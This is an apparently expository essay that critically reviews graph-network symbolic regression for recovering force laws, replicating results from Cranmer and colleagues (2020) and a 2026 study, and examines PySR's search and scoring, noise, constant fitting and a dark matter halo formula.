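Cranmer and colleagues simulated six kinds of force in two and three dimensions. They drew positions and velocities from a standard normal distribution, masses from a log-normal one, and charges from the values +1 and −1. Each simulation ran for 1,000 time steps. For four of the six forces, they published R² scores and recorded whether symbolic regression recovered the force law from the top entry. The table shows both results, with ✓ for a recovered law.

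| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 ✗ | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 ✗ | 0.185 ✗ |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 ✗ | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 ✗ | 0.425 ✗ |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 ✗ | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 ✗ |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 ✗ | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 ✗ |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 ✗ | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
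| Springs, 3D | 0.036 ✗ | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

Test accuracy was a poor guide to which network would give the correct law. For charges in a plane, the standard network had the lowest test error (49, against 50 for the bottleneck and 52 for L1), but its messages had an R² of 0.016 and gave no law. The bottleneck network's messages had an R² of 0.947 and gave the correct law. In three dimensions accuracy was an even worse guide, because the L1 network had both the lowest error (0.94) and the lowest R² (0.002).

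Errors of around 50 are a crude measure. The simulated force between two charges is 1/(r + 0.01)², which can reach 10,000 in a near-collision, so a few close encounters can hide differences everywhere else. But the networks also had similar errors and very different R² scores where the errors were small. For the 1/r law in a plane, the standard network had an error of 0.077 and an R² of 0.000, while the bottleneck network had an error of 0.069 and an R² of 1.000.

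The L1 failure is odd, because the same penalty worked for every other force in the table. Cranmer and colleagues don't mention it in the text of the 2020 paper. They write that the L1 networks show the highest correlations with the true forces, but in their own table L1 scores highest in only one of the eight systems (springs in three dimensions), ties with the bottleneck in three, and scores below it in four.

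The L1 messages may have been simple without being forces. The edge model may have sent only the sender's electric field, with the node model then multiplying it by q₁. Since charges are +1 or −1 with equal probability, such a message would equal the force for half of the receivers and minus the force for the rest. A single weighted sum fitted across all receivers would then score about zero, even though the message had a short formula. However, the search should have found that formula, and Cranmer and colleagues don't print what it returned.

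Near-collisions could also have lowered the score, since R² depends on squared errors and a few enormous forces can determine it. SymTorch's walkthrough computes R² twice, once for all messages and once without the 10% that fit worst, which is bound to make the second score look better. But inverse-square gravity has near-collisions too, and the L1 network scored 0.990 on it in two dimensions, so near-collisions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

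Or the penalty may have left more than two entries in use, so that the top two carried only part of the force. Counting the surviving entries would settle this, but the paper gives no count for the charges.

### Where the score and the search disagree

The KL column shows that R² doesn't predict very well whether the search will succeed. In three dimensions, the KL networks for springs and for the inverse-square law both had an R² of 0.214, yet the search recovered the spring law and not the inverse-square law. Part of the reason may be that the search used only the top entry while the score covers three, so a network with one good entry could give a correct formula and still score poorly.

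The success for springs is itself doubtful. Cranmer and colleagues print a formula for exactly this case, the KL network on springs in three dimensions, as an example of a failed fit:

0.57Δy + 0.32Δz

The spring force is proportional to (r − 1) and points along the line between the bodies, so a correct entry would be a weighted sum of displacements times (1 − 1/r). The printed formula lacks the 1/r part, which makes the spring push when it is shorter than its natural length of 1. For comparison, the L1 network on springs in a plane gave

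1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

which has both parts, with nearly equal coefficients.

The printed formula comes from Eureqa. The table comes from PySR, which allowed the same settings and number of steps for every force law. The difference in programs may account for the contradiction, but Cranmer and colleagues also report that the two programs gave equivalent results for formulas this simple when they had enough time. Either Eureqa stopped too early or something else differed between the two runs, and the paper doesn't say which.

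### The 2026 replication

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with the same four force laws. Each component of their networks had three hidden layers instead of two, and they ran PySR on two entries per network, so each network could produce two successes. The table gives the test error, then the number of entries from which PySR recovered the right form.

| Law (standard deviation of the accelerations) | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
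|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges (238) | 18.20; 0 | 19.12; 2* | 18.06; 1* | 39.80; 0 | 19.40; 2* |
| 1/r (9.4) | 0.26; 1 | 0.25; 2 | 0.32; 2 | 15.40; 0 | 0.28; 2* |
| 1/r² (314) | 24.07; 1* | 25.25; 2 | 21.67; 1* | 57.80; 2* | 23.77; 2 |
| Springs (7.5) | 0.24; 2* | 0.16; 2 | 0.20; 2* | 7.29; 2* | 0.23; 2 |

An asterisk means that Tan and colleagues attached a reservation to at least one of the successes.

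The results for the charges were much like those in 2020. The L1 and standard networks were the most accurate but yielded one correct entry between them, while the bottleneck and pruned networks had slightly larger errors and yielded two each. Across all four laws, the bottleneck and pruned networks succeeded on all eight entries, L1 on six, and the standard and KL networks on four each.

For charges, one bottleneck entry contains only Δx and the other only Δy. This is harmless, because it just means that the axes of the message happened to line up with those of the simulation. For springs, both entries fitted in the standard network contain only Δy, so the formulas have the right form but describe only the vertical half of the force. The network predicted accelerations well in both directions, so it must have carried most of the horizontal force in entries that nobody fitted.

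The standard for success was also fairly generous. One of the formulas that Tan and colleagues list as successful, from the L1 network for the inverse-square law, is

m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³

At a distance of 1, Δx + Δy is at most 1.41, so the stray constant is almost a third of the largest correct value. If the formula were literally true, the force would be stronger on one side of a body than on the other.

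Unrestricted networks never succeeded in 2020 but succeeded on half of their entries in 2026. The extra layer, the more lenient marking, and having two entries for the search to try may each have helped. Chance may also have contributed, because without a penalty the amount of irrelevant variation in an entry depends on the random starting weights. Neither table shows how much the results vary between training runs.

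The KL results are the least stable. In 2020 the search recovered the 1/r law from KL networks but not the inverse-square law, and in 2026 the results were reversed. The 2026 KL network for the 1/r law had a mean error of 15.4, larger than the standard deviation of the accelerations it was supposed to predict. For springs the error was about as large as the standard deviation, but both entries gave the right form. So a network can predict badly and still have readable messages. The noise penalizes irrelevant variation in the messages, which helps the search, but it also penalizes precision.

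For forces, where the number of dimensions is known, the results favour the bottleneck, which is the simplest of the four methods and succeeded in every case in both papers. Pruning matched it in 2026 but also requires knowing the number of dimensions. The L1 penalty is more useful when the number of components is unknown, as with the dark matter. Given the failure on charges, though, it makes sense to count the remaining entries before fitting a formula to any of them.

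## Fitting a formula to one component

After training, the researcher fits a separate formula to each message entry worth keeping. For an entry from one of Tan and colleagues' pruned networks, trained on the inverse-square law in a plane, a correct formula would be m₂ times a weighted sum of Δx and Δy, divided by r³, plus an arbitrary constant.

### Variables and operators

The search uses a table of the edge model's recorded inputs and outputs. Tan and colleagues took 5,000 random rows from their test set, whereas Cranmer and colleagues had used their training set. The network trained on 700,000 samples in 2026, but a formula with three or four constants needs far less data, and a smaller table makes each candidate formula quicker to check.

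The 2026 edge model has twelve inputs, six for each body. Tan and colleagues gave the search seven variables: the displacements Δx and Δy, the distance r, the two masses and the two charges. They added 0.01 to r because the simulator does the same to avoid dividing by zero. They left out the velocities, so this search could not have found a drag force.

Without r, the search could not have found the inverse-square law either. Tan and colleagues allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, the inverse 1/x, exponentials and logarithms, and they limited the argument of an exponential or logarithm to a single symbol. Those operators can't produce a square root of Δx² + Δy², so they can't produce r³ from coordinates, however long the search runs. (How far a helpful choice of variables gives away the answer is a matter for testing the finished formula.)

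The same thing happens outside mechanics. Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, simulated how *E. coli* bacteria adapt to a change in nutrients. Three equations describe the process, and two of them contain the growth rate

λ = 10.04ψφ/(ψ + 0.005)

where ψ is the ratio of free amino acids to protein and φ is the share of protein devoted to ribosomes. With λ among the inputs, symbolic regression recovered all three equations from noise-free data. Without it, the search recovered only the equation that does not contain λ. In those data ψ was on average about eight times as large as 0.005, so the fraction ψ/(ψ + 0.005) hardly varied, and the search had little evidence that it was there.

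Symbolic regression needs a complexity weight for each operator as well as a list of allowed operators. In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues let Eureqa use the four arithmetic operations, comparisons, powers, exponentials, logarithms and the conditional IF. They counted powers, exponentials, logarithms and IF as three symbols each and everything else as one. Tan and colleagues also counted exponentials and logarithms as three, and they limited a formula's total complexity to 25.

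For the entry above, the correct formula uses 18 symbols, somewhat fewer than the cap allowed. The factor inv(r × r × r), where inv means the inverse, takes six symbols, and Δx + 0.59 × Δy takes five. The mass, the overall scale and the added constant take one each, and joining the pieces takes four more operators. The 2026 operators could not express every law in the 2020 experiments. The force that switches off at short distances needs a conditional, which Tan and colleagues did not include.

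### How PySR searches

PySR stores each formula as a tree. In m₂ × Δx, for instance, the multiplication is a node with two branches, m₂ and Δx. The program starts with several separate populations of trees and improves them using a procedure that Tan and colleagues summarise in their appendix.

Within each population, PySR holds many small tournaments. In each, it draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and ranks them by fitness, which combines accuracy and simplicity. The fittest wins with a fixed probability. If it doesn't win, the next fittest has the same chance, and so on. Letting a less fit formula win occasionally is useful because a formula that fits badly now may be one change away from fitting well.

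PySR then copies the winner and alters the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node. For example, it might turn m₂Δx/r² into m₂Δx/r³ by dividing by another r. In a crossover, the winner and the next fittest formula exchange branches. If those two are m₂Δx/r and Δy/r³, swapping the parts that contain r gives m₂Δx/r³ and Δy/r. PySR accepts or rejects an altered formula with a probability that depends on its fitness.

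After a set number of tournaments, PySR may simplify formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and optimise their constants. It uses a separate numerical optimiser for the constants because random mutation is good at putting a constant in the right place but poor at finding its value. The optimiser can get from 0.5 to 0.59 in a few steps. Some formulas then migrate to other populations. Keeping the populations apart for a while makes it harder for one early success to crowd out all the alternatives, and migration later spreads the successful formulas.

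PySR updates the Pareto front throughout the run. It omits a level of complexity if the best formula at that level is no more accurate than a simpler one, so the front usually has gaps. Tan and colleagues ran 7,000 iterations per fit, which took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max processor.

### Choosing a formula from the list

Longer formulas usually fit better, so accuracy alone would nearly always favour the last one on the list. Both groups instead look for the formula that brings the largest fall in error for the complexity it adds. For the formula in row j of the list, the score is

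score = −log(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1})

with natural logarithms. Only ratios of errors matter, which is helpful here because the scale of a message is arbitrary.

The table gives the last five formulas for the pruned network's entry, with the overall scale written as c and the added constant 0.08 left out of each. Across the six simpler formulas, the error falls only from 0.0888 to 0.0843.

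| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | cΔx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.102 |
| 14 | cm₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.146 |
| 16 | cm₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.340 |
| 18 | cm₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.354 |
| 20 | c(m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.012 |

At complexity 16, the score is −log(0.0260/0.0513)/2 = 0.340. At complexity 18, it is −log(0.0128/0.0260)/2 = 0.354, so the correct form has the highest score by a small margin. If its loss had been 0.0132 instead of 0.0128, the complexity-16 formula would have scored higher, even though that formula puts the axis at 45 degrees instead of about 31. The complexity-16 formula does have the right dependence on mass and distance. The last formula adds 0.06 to the mass, which barely reduces the loss, so its score is low.

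The published list has two small errors. The winning formula is missing an overall scale factor. As printed, it has only 16 symbols, and the formula below it has a factor of 0.01 in that place. The formula at complexity 16 has a factor of −0.01, but the minus sign must be a misprint, since a force pointing the wrong way would not halve the error.

For the inverse-square law in 2020, the margin between the candidate formulas was just as small, and the more complete formula was not chosen. These are the main candidates from a bottleneck network, with errors in the units of that network's messages.

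| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.255 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.099 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.319 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.248 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.012 |

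Cranmer and colleagues say they shade the row with the largest drop and treat it as the best model. Based on the printed errors, that should be the row at complexity 12, which leaves out Δx. The formula at complexity 20 includes both directions and has about a ninth of the error, but its score is lower, at 0.416 against 0.435.

The program's choice depends on the search having found a poor formula, −184Δy/r², which omits mass and has the wrong power of distance. The score at complexity 12 measures the improvement over this formula. If the search had missed it, the score would have measured the improvement over the formula at complexity 6, which has an error of 1,520.9. The score would then have been log(1520.9/160.3)/6 = 0.375, and the formula with both directions would have won. It is therefore better for a researcher to read the whole list than to accept the program's choice, and to look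 closely at any second peak in the scores.

The choice was clearer for the 1/r law. The formula (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² scores 0.84, and the next-highest scorer, which has only Δx, scores 0.68. The next formula on the list adds the offset of −0.238. It reduces the error from 0.47 to 0.42 but scores only 0.05, so the rule discards the offset even though the network may have one.

Cranmer and colleagues justify the score by its performance in tests on a variety of known equations, where it picked the best-recovered solutions. The score does not account for which features of a formula matter to a physicist.

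### Missing directions and stray constants

Dropping Δx from the 2020 formula is a smaller mistake than it looks, because the two coefficients, 19.9 and −154, put the axis of that message entry only about 7 degrees from the y axis. A message entry could validly measure the force along the y axis alone, as long as another entry covered the rest. But the node model was trained on the original entry, so replacing that entry with the shorter formula would change the node model's input.

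The constant 6.07 in the longer formula is harder to explain, because nothing in the inverse-square law corresponds to it. Removing it, along with its plus sign, would reduce the complexity to 18. The best formula the search found at that complexity has an error of 42.3, so unless the search missed the version without the constant, removing it more than doubles the error. The constant therefore appears to describe something the network does. For a sender of mass 1, it has the same effect as shifting Δy by 6.07/154, or about 0.04.

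A formula for charges from the 2026 experiments has a similar error. Where the law has r³ in the denominator, the formula has (r + 0.036)r². This weakens the force by only about 3.5% at a distance of 1, but by 27% at a distance of 0.1. The search probably copied this error accurately from the network. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so it has trouble fitting a force that rises so steeply when two particles nearly collide.

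### Conditionals in place of smooth functions

A conditional can crudely approximate almost any function. The failed formula for the 1/r law in three dimensions, from a network with unrestricted messages, contains IF(Δz > 0, 0.021, 0.067) in place of the force's direction. Under the 2020 complexity weights, this expression counts as eight symbols: three for IF, one for the comparison, and four for the variable and the three numbers.

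The smooth dependence that the step replaces is a weighted sum of Δx, Δy and Δz divided by r. Writing it takes thirteen symbols, counting three coefficients, three displacements, the distance and six operators. A step takes fewer symbols and captures part of the variation, so the search can favor it. In this case the messages were hardly related to the force in any direction, and a better search might not have helped. But when a quantity should vary smoothly, a conditional in its formula is a reason to suspect either the fit or the message.

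Leaving IF out would prevent such fits, but it would also make laws with a real switch impossible to find. Someone who doesn't know whether the law has a switch could run the search with and without IF and compare the errors.

### Noise

One of the bacterial equations in the neural ODE study shows what noise can do. (A neural ODE is a network that learns a system's rate of change and can then simulate its behaviour over time.) The equation is

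dψ/dt = 2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ

From noise-free simulation data, PySR recovered all four terms, with constants of 2.076 and 3.77. When Ioannou and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to every data point, the highest-scoring formula became 1.409 − λ. Since λ averaged 1.410 over the run, under this formula the amino acid ratio falls whenever growth is faster than average.

The search had to fit slopes, which Ioannou and colleagues calculated from data points only 0.01 hours apart. At that spacing, with ψ at about 0.03, even 5% errors produce a typical error of roughly 0.06 in the slope, which is about as much as the slope itself varies over the run.

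The score favoured a short formula because longer ones were not much more accurate. Going from complexity 4 to complexity 19 lowers the error by only 28%. A different selection rule would not have recovered the true equation, because it was not on the list. Constants counted as two symbols in this study, so the true equation has a complexity of 13. The list has no entry at 13 because nothing the search found at that level improved on the simpler formulas.

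Ioannou and colleagues also trained a neural ODE on a tenth of the noisy data and used it to generate a complete, smooth dataset for PySR. This worked better. For one equation, the top-scoring formula was

5.93(ψ/(ψ + 0.1604) − χ)

where χ is the fraction of protein synthesis that goes into making ribosomes. The true constants are 6 and 0.1609. The search had failed to find this equation in the noisy data themselves.

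But when a network smooths the data, a wrong formula can match the network's output better than the true equation does. This problem also affects edge models. A second equation has the true form λ(χ − φ), which PySR listed at complexity 5 with a score of 0.865. A longer formula, close to (1.133 + χ)(χ − φ), had about a fifteenth of the error on the network's output and scored 1.243. Ioannou and colleagues count the equation as recovered, and its form is on the list, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have had good reason to choose the longer formula.

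A trained network makes the same error every time it receives the same inputs, so its errors form a pattern that a longer formula can fit. Collecting more data does not remove this pattern, though it would average out random errors.

### Badly fitted constants

The search can also reject a formula with the correct structure because its constants were fitted badly. Suppose the data follow y = sin(5x) for x between 0 and 10, and the search proposes sin(ax). If the optimiser starts at a = 1, the two waves are out of step almost everywhere, and a small change in a doesn't fix this. The optimiser soon settles on a nearby value that fits slightly better than the values around it. The error is still large, so the search discards the right formula.

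Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, measured how often this happens. They studied LLM-SR, a program in which a language model proposes the structures, on 129 test problems. When they refitted the constants of discarded candidates more carefully, on average 22% would have beaten the formula the program had kept at the time, and in the worst run 66% would have.

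In a second test, Wang and colleagues compared four methods of fitting constants on 200 promising candidates from real searches. They counted a candidate as lost if a method left it with a much larger error than the best of the four did. BFGS, a widely used optimiser, lost 70% of the candidates when run from a single starting point and 54.5% when run from several random ones. Their own method, SAGE-Fit, lost 9.5%, but its median time per candidate was 0.57 seconds, compared with 0.16 for a single BFGS run.

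SAGE-Fit searches only for the constants that linear least squares can't solve for directly. In a sin(bx + c), it searches for b and c, because once they have values, least squares gives the best a. It picks starting points that give different curves, because different values can give the same curve, as c = 0 and c = 2π do here.

The distinction suggests that simple force laws are fairly safe. In m₂(aΔx + bΔy)/r³ + d, least squares can find all three constants without getting stuck in a false minimum. A fit is more likely to get stuck when the law contains an unknown exponent, a decay length inside an exponential, or a constant like the 0.036 in (r + 0.036). A researcher who suspects such a law can write down its structure by hand and fit the constants from many starting points.

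### How good the programs are now

The best-known test set for symbolic regression consists of physics equations compiled for the AI Feynman project. Eureqa solved 71 of 100 in 2019. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) report in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* that their program exactly recovered all 120 equations in the current noise-free version, which they describe as the first perfect result.

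Their program, NestyNet-SR, also begins by fitting a neural network. It uses the network's derivatives to find ways of splitting the problem. A function f is a product of one part that depends on x and another that depends on y if

f · ∂²f/∂x∂y − (∂f/∂x)(∂f/∂y) = 0

One test equation is y = μ√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²), with four inputs. The product test separates μ from the rest. A second test shows that the remaining part depends only on B₁² + B₂² + B₃², because its gradient always points along the vector (B₁, B₂, B₃). This leaves two functions of one variable, both easy to identify. Graph networks allow a similar division, but the researcher chooses it in advance.

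This approach needs very accurate derivatives. Ibata and colleagues note that the tests become unreliable when second derivatives are off by about 10%, and they designed a special type of network to avoid this. The program also has a library of templates for common physics expressions, such as square roots of sums of squares. The perfect score is impressive, but it was achieved on textbook physics equations, which suit such a library, so it is weaker evidence that the program can recover laws of an unfamiliar form.

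For noisy data, they claim only that a statistical audit certifies which structures survive. The program sets aside some data before the search begins and uses them only after the list of candidates is final. Starting from the simplest candidate, it accepts a more complex one only if the improvement on those data is larger than chance would explain. The score that Cranmer and colleagues used lacks this safeguard because it rewards any fall in error on the data used for the fit. Such an audit would not catch errors that a network makes consistently, because the data set aside would contain them too.

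A formula can fit the data well and still be the wrong equation. For example, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *MOSAIC-SR* that a polynomial can follow an exponential almost perfectly over a narrow range. Their main benchmark, SRSD-Feynman, makes such a close match harder to achieve by sampling the variables over physically realistic ranges, often many orders of magnitude wide. Their program uses a pretrained network to generate possible structures, then runs 24 local searches that correct these structures and refit the constants. Zheng and colleagues report that it recovered more equations exactly than any competitor on every benchmark they tried, including a version of SRSD-Feynman with irrelevant extra variables. It was among the top two in predictive accuracy.

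Results are much worse on unfamiliar equations. The 129 problems that Wang and colleagues used combine known scientific terms with invented ones, so a program cannot succeed by recalling textbook equations. With 30 minutes per problem, PySR recovered the exact form of about 4% of them (roughly five). It recovered about fifteen when SAGE-Fit replaced its usual optimiser. Standard PySR recovered none of the physics equations, although its formulas left only about 0.5% of the variance unexplained.

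These problems are harder than the force laws in the particle experiments, which need about twenty symbols and have no constants inside sines or exponentials. PySR's success with inverse-square forces therefore doesn't guarantee that it would recover a more complicated law from an equally good network.

As Ibata and colleagues note, Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard in its general form. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The longest equation in the AI Feynman set has 40 nodes, and even with the shape of its tree fixed, there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the operators and variables. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that Newton's law is hard to find. Programs can search spaces far too large to enumerate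 by exploiting structure in the equations that physicists use.

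## Putting the formula back and testing it

Each formula has so far been fitted only to one part of a trained network. To test whether the formulas describe the original data, the researcher replaces the network with them. In a graph network, one formula replaces the edge model and another replaces the node model, while the edge model's outputs, called messages, are still summed as before. Substituting the edge formula into the node formula gives a single equation that predicts the data without any neural components.

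Even if both formulas match their components closely, the combined equation can fit the data badly. It is an approximation of an approximation, and summing the messages increases the error. If the message formula is too high by a small amount ε for every neighbour, a node with 100 neighbours gets a total that is too high by 100ε. If the errors have random signs, the total is still typically off by about 10ε. The node formula's inputs then differ from those used to fit it.

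### Refitting the constants

In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the form of each formula from the search and refitting all the constants together on the original training data. This helps because the search minimises the error in the message, and message errors of the same size can have a large effect on the prediction or almost none. A joint fit minimises the prediction error itself, and a constant in one formula can make up for a small mistake in the other.

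Refitting can change an exponent if the formula contains it as an adjustable constant, but it can't add a missing variable or replace a wrong operator.

Refitting too many constants can also make a formula less accurate. Yao and colleagues, whose formulas for molecules and materials are much longer, refit all the coefficients to the target in the same way. They had data for 642 molecules on the energy change when each dissolves in water. A version of their model with 3,159 adjustable numbers had a test error of 1.40 kcal/mol, while a version with 389 had an error of 1.16 kcal/mol.

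SymTorch instead puts the formula into the network, holds the formula fixed, and lets the remaining weights train further. Tan and colleagues present this as a way to compensate for the formula's errors. But a good score after this training is weaker evidence for the formula, because the neural parts may have learned to correct its mistakes. For example, if a message formula wrongly lacked a factor of the receiver's mass, the node model could supply it. Such correction is impossible once formulas have replaced every neural part.

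### A formula for dark matter halos

The 2020 paper's main example of the whole procedure had no known answer. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, and it gathers into clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms stars. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict the overdensity at each halo from the properties of that halo and its neighbours. Overdensity is

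δ = (ρ − ⟨ρ⟩)/⟨ρ⟩

where ρ is the density of matter around the halo and ⟨ρ⟩ is the average density. A value of 0 is average, and a value of 1 is twice the average.

They used the final, present-day step of one simulation, which contains 215,854 halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity. They connected every pair of halos within 50 distance units of each other (one unit is about 3 million light years), which gave 30,437,218 directed edges. The paper reports an average of 71 neighbours per halo, but dividing the number of edges by the number of halos gives 141. The smaller number probably counts each pair once.

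The L1 penalty left one active message entry out of 100, so the search needed only one formula for the message and one for the node model. Cranmer and colleagues fitted the message formula to random pairs of halos and the node formula to random halos with their summed messages. With refitted constants, the result is

δᵢ = −0.156 + eᵢ/(3.80 + 0.0809Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σ (0.438 + Mⱼ)/(7.06 + (15.5rᵢⱼ)^20.3)

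where Mᵢ is the halo's own mass, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and rᵢⱼ is the distance to each neighbour.

For comparison, they fitted a formula that a physicist might write by hand. It sums the masses of all neighbours within 20 units, multiplies the total by 0.0529 + 0.000927Mᵢ, and adds a small constant. They also repeated the whole analysis without giving the network any masses.

| Prediction | What it adds up over the neighbours | Constants | Mean absolute error |
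|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every halo | nothing | 1 | 0.421 |
| Hand-made formula | mass within 20 units | 3 | 0.121 |
| Found by the search, without mass | relative speed plus a constant, weighted by distance | 7 | 0.120 |
| Found by the search, with mass | mass plus a constant, weighted by distance | 7 | 0.0882 |

The formula with mass has 27% lower error than the hand-made one. It also has more freedom, including a distance scale that the fit can adjust, while the hand-made formula has a fixed radius.

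### What the sharp radius means

Cranmer and colleagues explain the distance term by noting that closer halos should have more influence. But with an exponent of 20.3, distance hardly matters until a neighbour is close to a particular radius R, where the two terms in the denominator are equal. A neighbour has 99% of the full weight at 0.8R, 90% at 0.9R, 13% at 1.1R and 2% at 1.2R. The sum is therefore almost the same as the hand-made formula, which adds up everything inside a sphere.

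The constants give R = 7.06^(1/20.3)/15.5, or about 0.071. This can't be in the paper's distance units, because halos in the simulation are roughly 15 units apart on average and hardly any would have a neighbour within 0.071 units. Cranmer and colleagues must have rescaled the distances before the fit, though they don't say how.

A plausible explanation is that Cranmer and colleagues divided the positions by their standard deviation, a common way to prepare inputs for a neural network. The numbers of halos and edges imply a cubic simulation box about 930 units wide, or slightly wider because halos cluster. Coordinates spread evenly across such a box have a standard deviation of about 270 units, which would make R about 19 units, close to the 20 units they give as their smoothing radius.

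That match matters because the target is a smoothed density. If they calculated it by averaging over a sphere with a radius of 20 units, all matter inside the sphere counts equally and matter outside doesn't count. A formula with a sharp edge at 20 units would then just reproduce the definition of the target, and we would learn nothing from the edge about how halos affect one another. *How the Galaxy-Halo Connection Depends on Large-Scale Environment* (2024) defines overdensity this way, as the summed mass of all subhalos within a chosen radius.

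The 2020 paper doesn't specify the shape of the smoothing filter. The fit suggests a sharp edge, because such a steep exponent would be hard to reconcile with a Gaussian filter, whose weight falls off gradually. The other fits also suggest this. In the formula without mass, the exponent is 13.2 and the constant in the denominator is 50.2 instead of 7.06, yet R is still 0.071. R is also 0.071 in a fit to only 80% of the halos.

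If this reading is right, the new part of the formula is how it converts a list of halos into a density of matter. The constant 0.438 adds the same weight to every halo regardless of its mass, so five halos of mass 1 contribute 7.2 to the numerator, while one halo of mass 5 contributes 5.4. The hand-made formula treats both cases alike.

More puzzlingly, a heavier central halo with the same neighbours raises the hand-made formula's prediction but lowers the new formula's. Cranmer and colleagues write that the new formula captures a well-known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment, but they don't discuss the change of sign. They left a detailed interpretation to a future astrophysics study.

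The formula without mass does about as well as the hand-made formula, which uses mass. Cranmer and colleagues suggest that the relative speed of two halos stands in for mass, since heavier halos accelerate their neighbours more. However, the formula without mass also adds a constant, 1.54, for every neighbour inside the radius, so some of its accuracy may come from counting halos. The paper doesn't report how well a count alone would do.

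Later astrophysicists seem to have adopted the method more than the formula. In *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023), one team trained a graph network to predict Ωm, a measure of how much matter the universe contains, and used PySR to fit formulas to the network's parts. Tan and colleagues still cited the halo formula in 2026 as a discovery that outperformed hand-designed models, but did not retest it. The formula also received little expert scrutiny at first. One of the four reviewers of Cranmer and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, admitted lacking the expertise to judge the new formula.

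### The densest halos

Cranmer and colleagues also tested whether the formula holds for halos denser than any in the fit. They set aside the 20% of halos with δ above 1, trained a new network on the rest and repeated the search. The search returned a formula they call functionally identical, and they fitted its constants to the same 80% of halos.

| Mean absolute error | Halos used for training | Densest 20% |
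|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on the training halos, but its error more than doubled on the dense halos, while the formula's error rose by only 10%.

The formula's shape makes this result easy to understand. For a central halo of a given mass, the prediction rises linearly with the mass inside the sphere. If the target is an average over a sphere, there is no reason for that line to bend at δ = 1. The network, by contrast, has around 600,000 weights, and no training examples constrained its output for the densest halos.

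This result still comes from one network, one cutoff and one simulation. The dense halos are also in the same simulation box as the others, so a halo just above the cutoff may share most of its neighbours with a halo just below it. The simulation was the first of a larger set, and scoring the formula on another simulation from that set would have been a harder test.

The hand-made formula is missing from the comparison too. It is also linear in the neighbours' mass, so its error might have stayed just as steady. In that case, the test would support simple formulas in general rather than the recovered one specifically.

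The weighted average of the formula's two errors is 0.083, which is unexpectedly lower than the 0.0882 reported for the same formula fitted to all the halos. If the full fit had minimised the average error, it could not have done worse than constants fitted without the densest 20%. Cranmer and colleagues may have minimised squared errors instead, or measured the 0.0882 on different halos. Either way, differences of a few percent between these figures mean little, but the gap between 0.142 and 0.0892 is much too large to explain in this way.

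In this test, the formula extrapolated much better than the network it came from. Cranmer and colleagues limit their conclusion to "this problem". A formula with a spurious term could also go wrong outside the training range. For example, if it divides by a quantity that happens to stay above zero in the training data, it could produce enormous errors where that quantity is close to zero.

### Does the researcher supply the answer?

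One possible objection is that these experiments recover known laws because the researchers had already built in most of each law. In the inverse-square experiments, the graph network is designed so that bodies act on each other in pairs and the effects add up. During training, Cranmer and colleagues shifted all the positions by random amounts so that the network would learn to use only relative positions. They then supplied the displacements and the distance as variables for the search, and included the conditional IF among its operators, which is necessary to express one of their six force laws. The search still had to find which masses and charges appear in the law, and which power of the distance.

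Researchers also use what they already know to judge whether a search has succeeded. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the formula from the three-dimensional inverse-square simulation has no Δz. This can be correct, since a single message entry only has to cover one direction. But someone who didn't know the law might conclude that nothing pulls the bodies in the z direction.

Even the choice of what to fit leaves room for judgement. In the work on Ωm, the researchers found a formula for the sum of two quantities that the network computes at each node, instead of fitting one of the two directly. (The solar system model assumes still more, because Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into it.)

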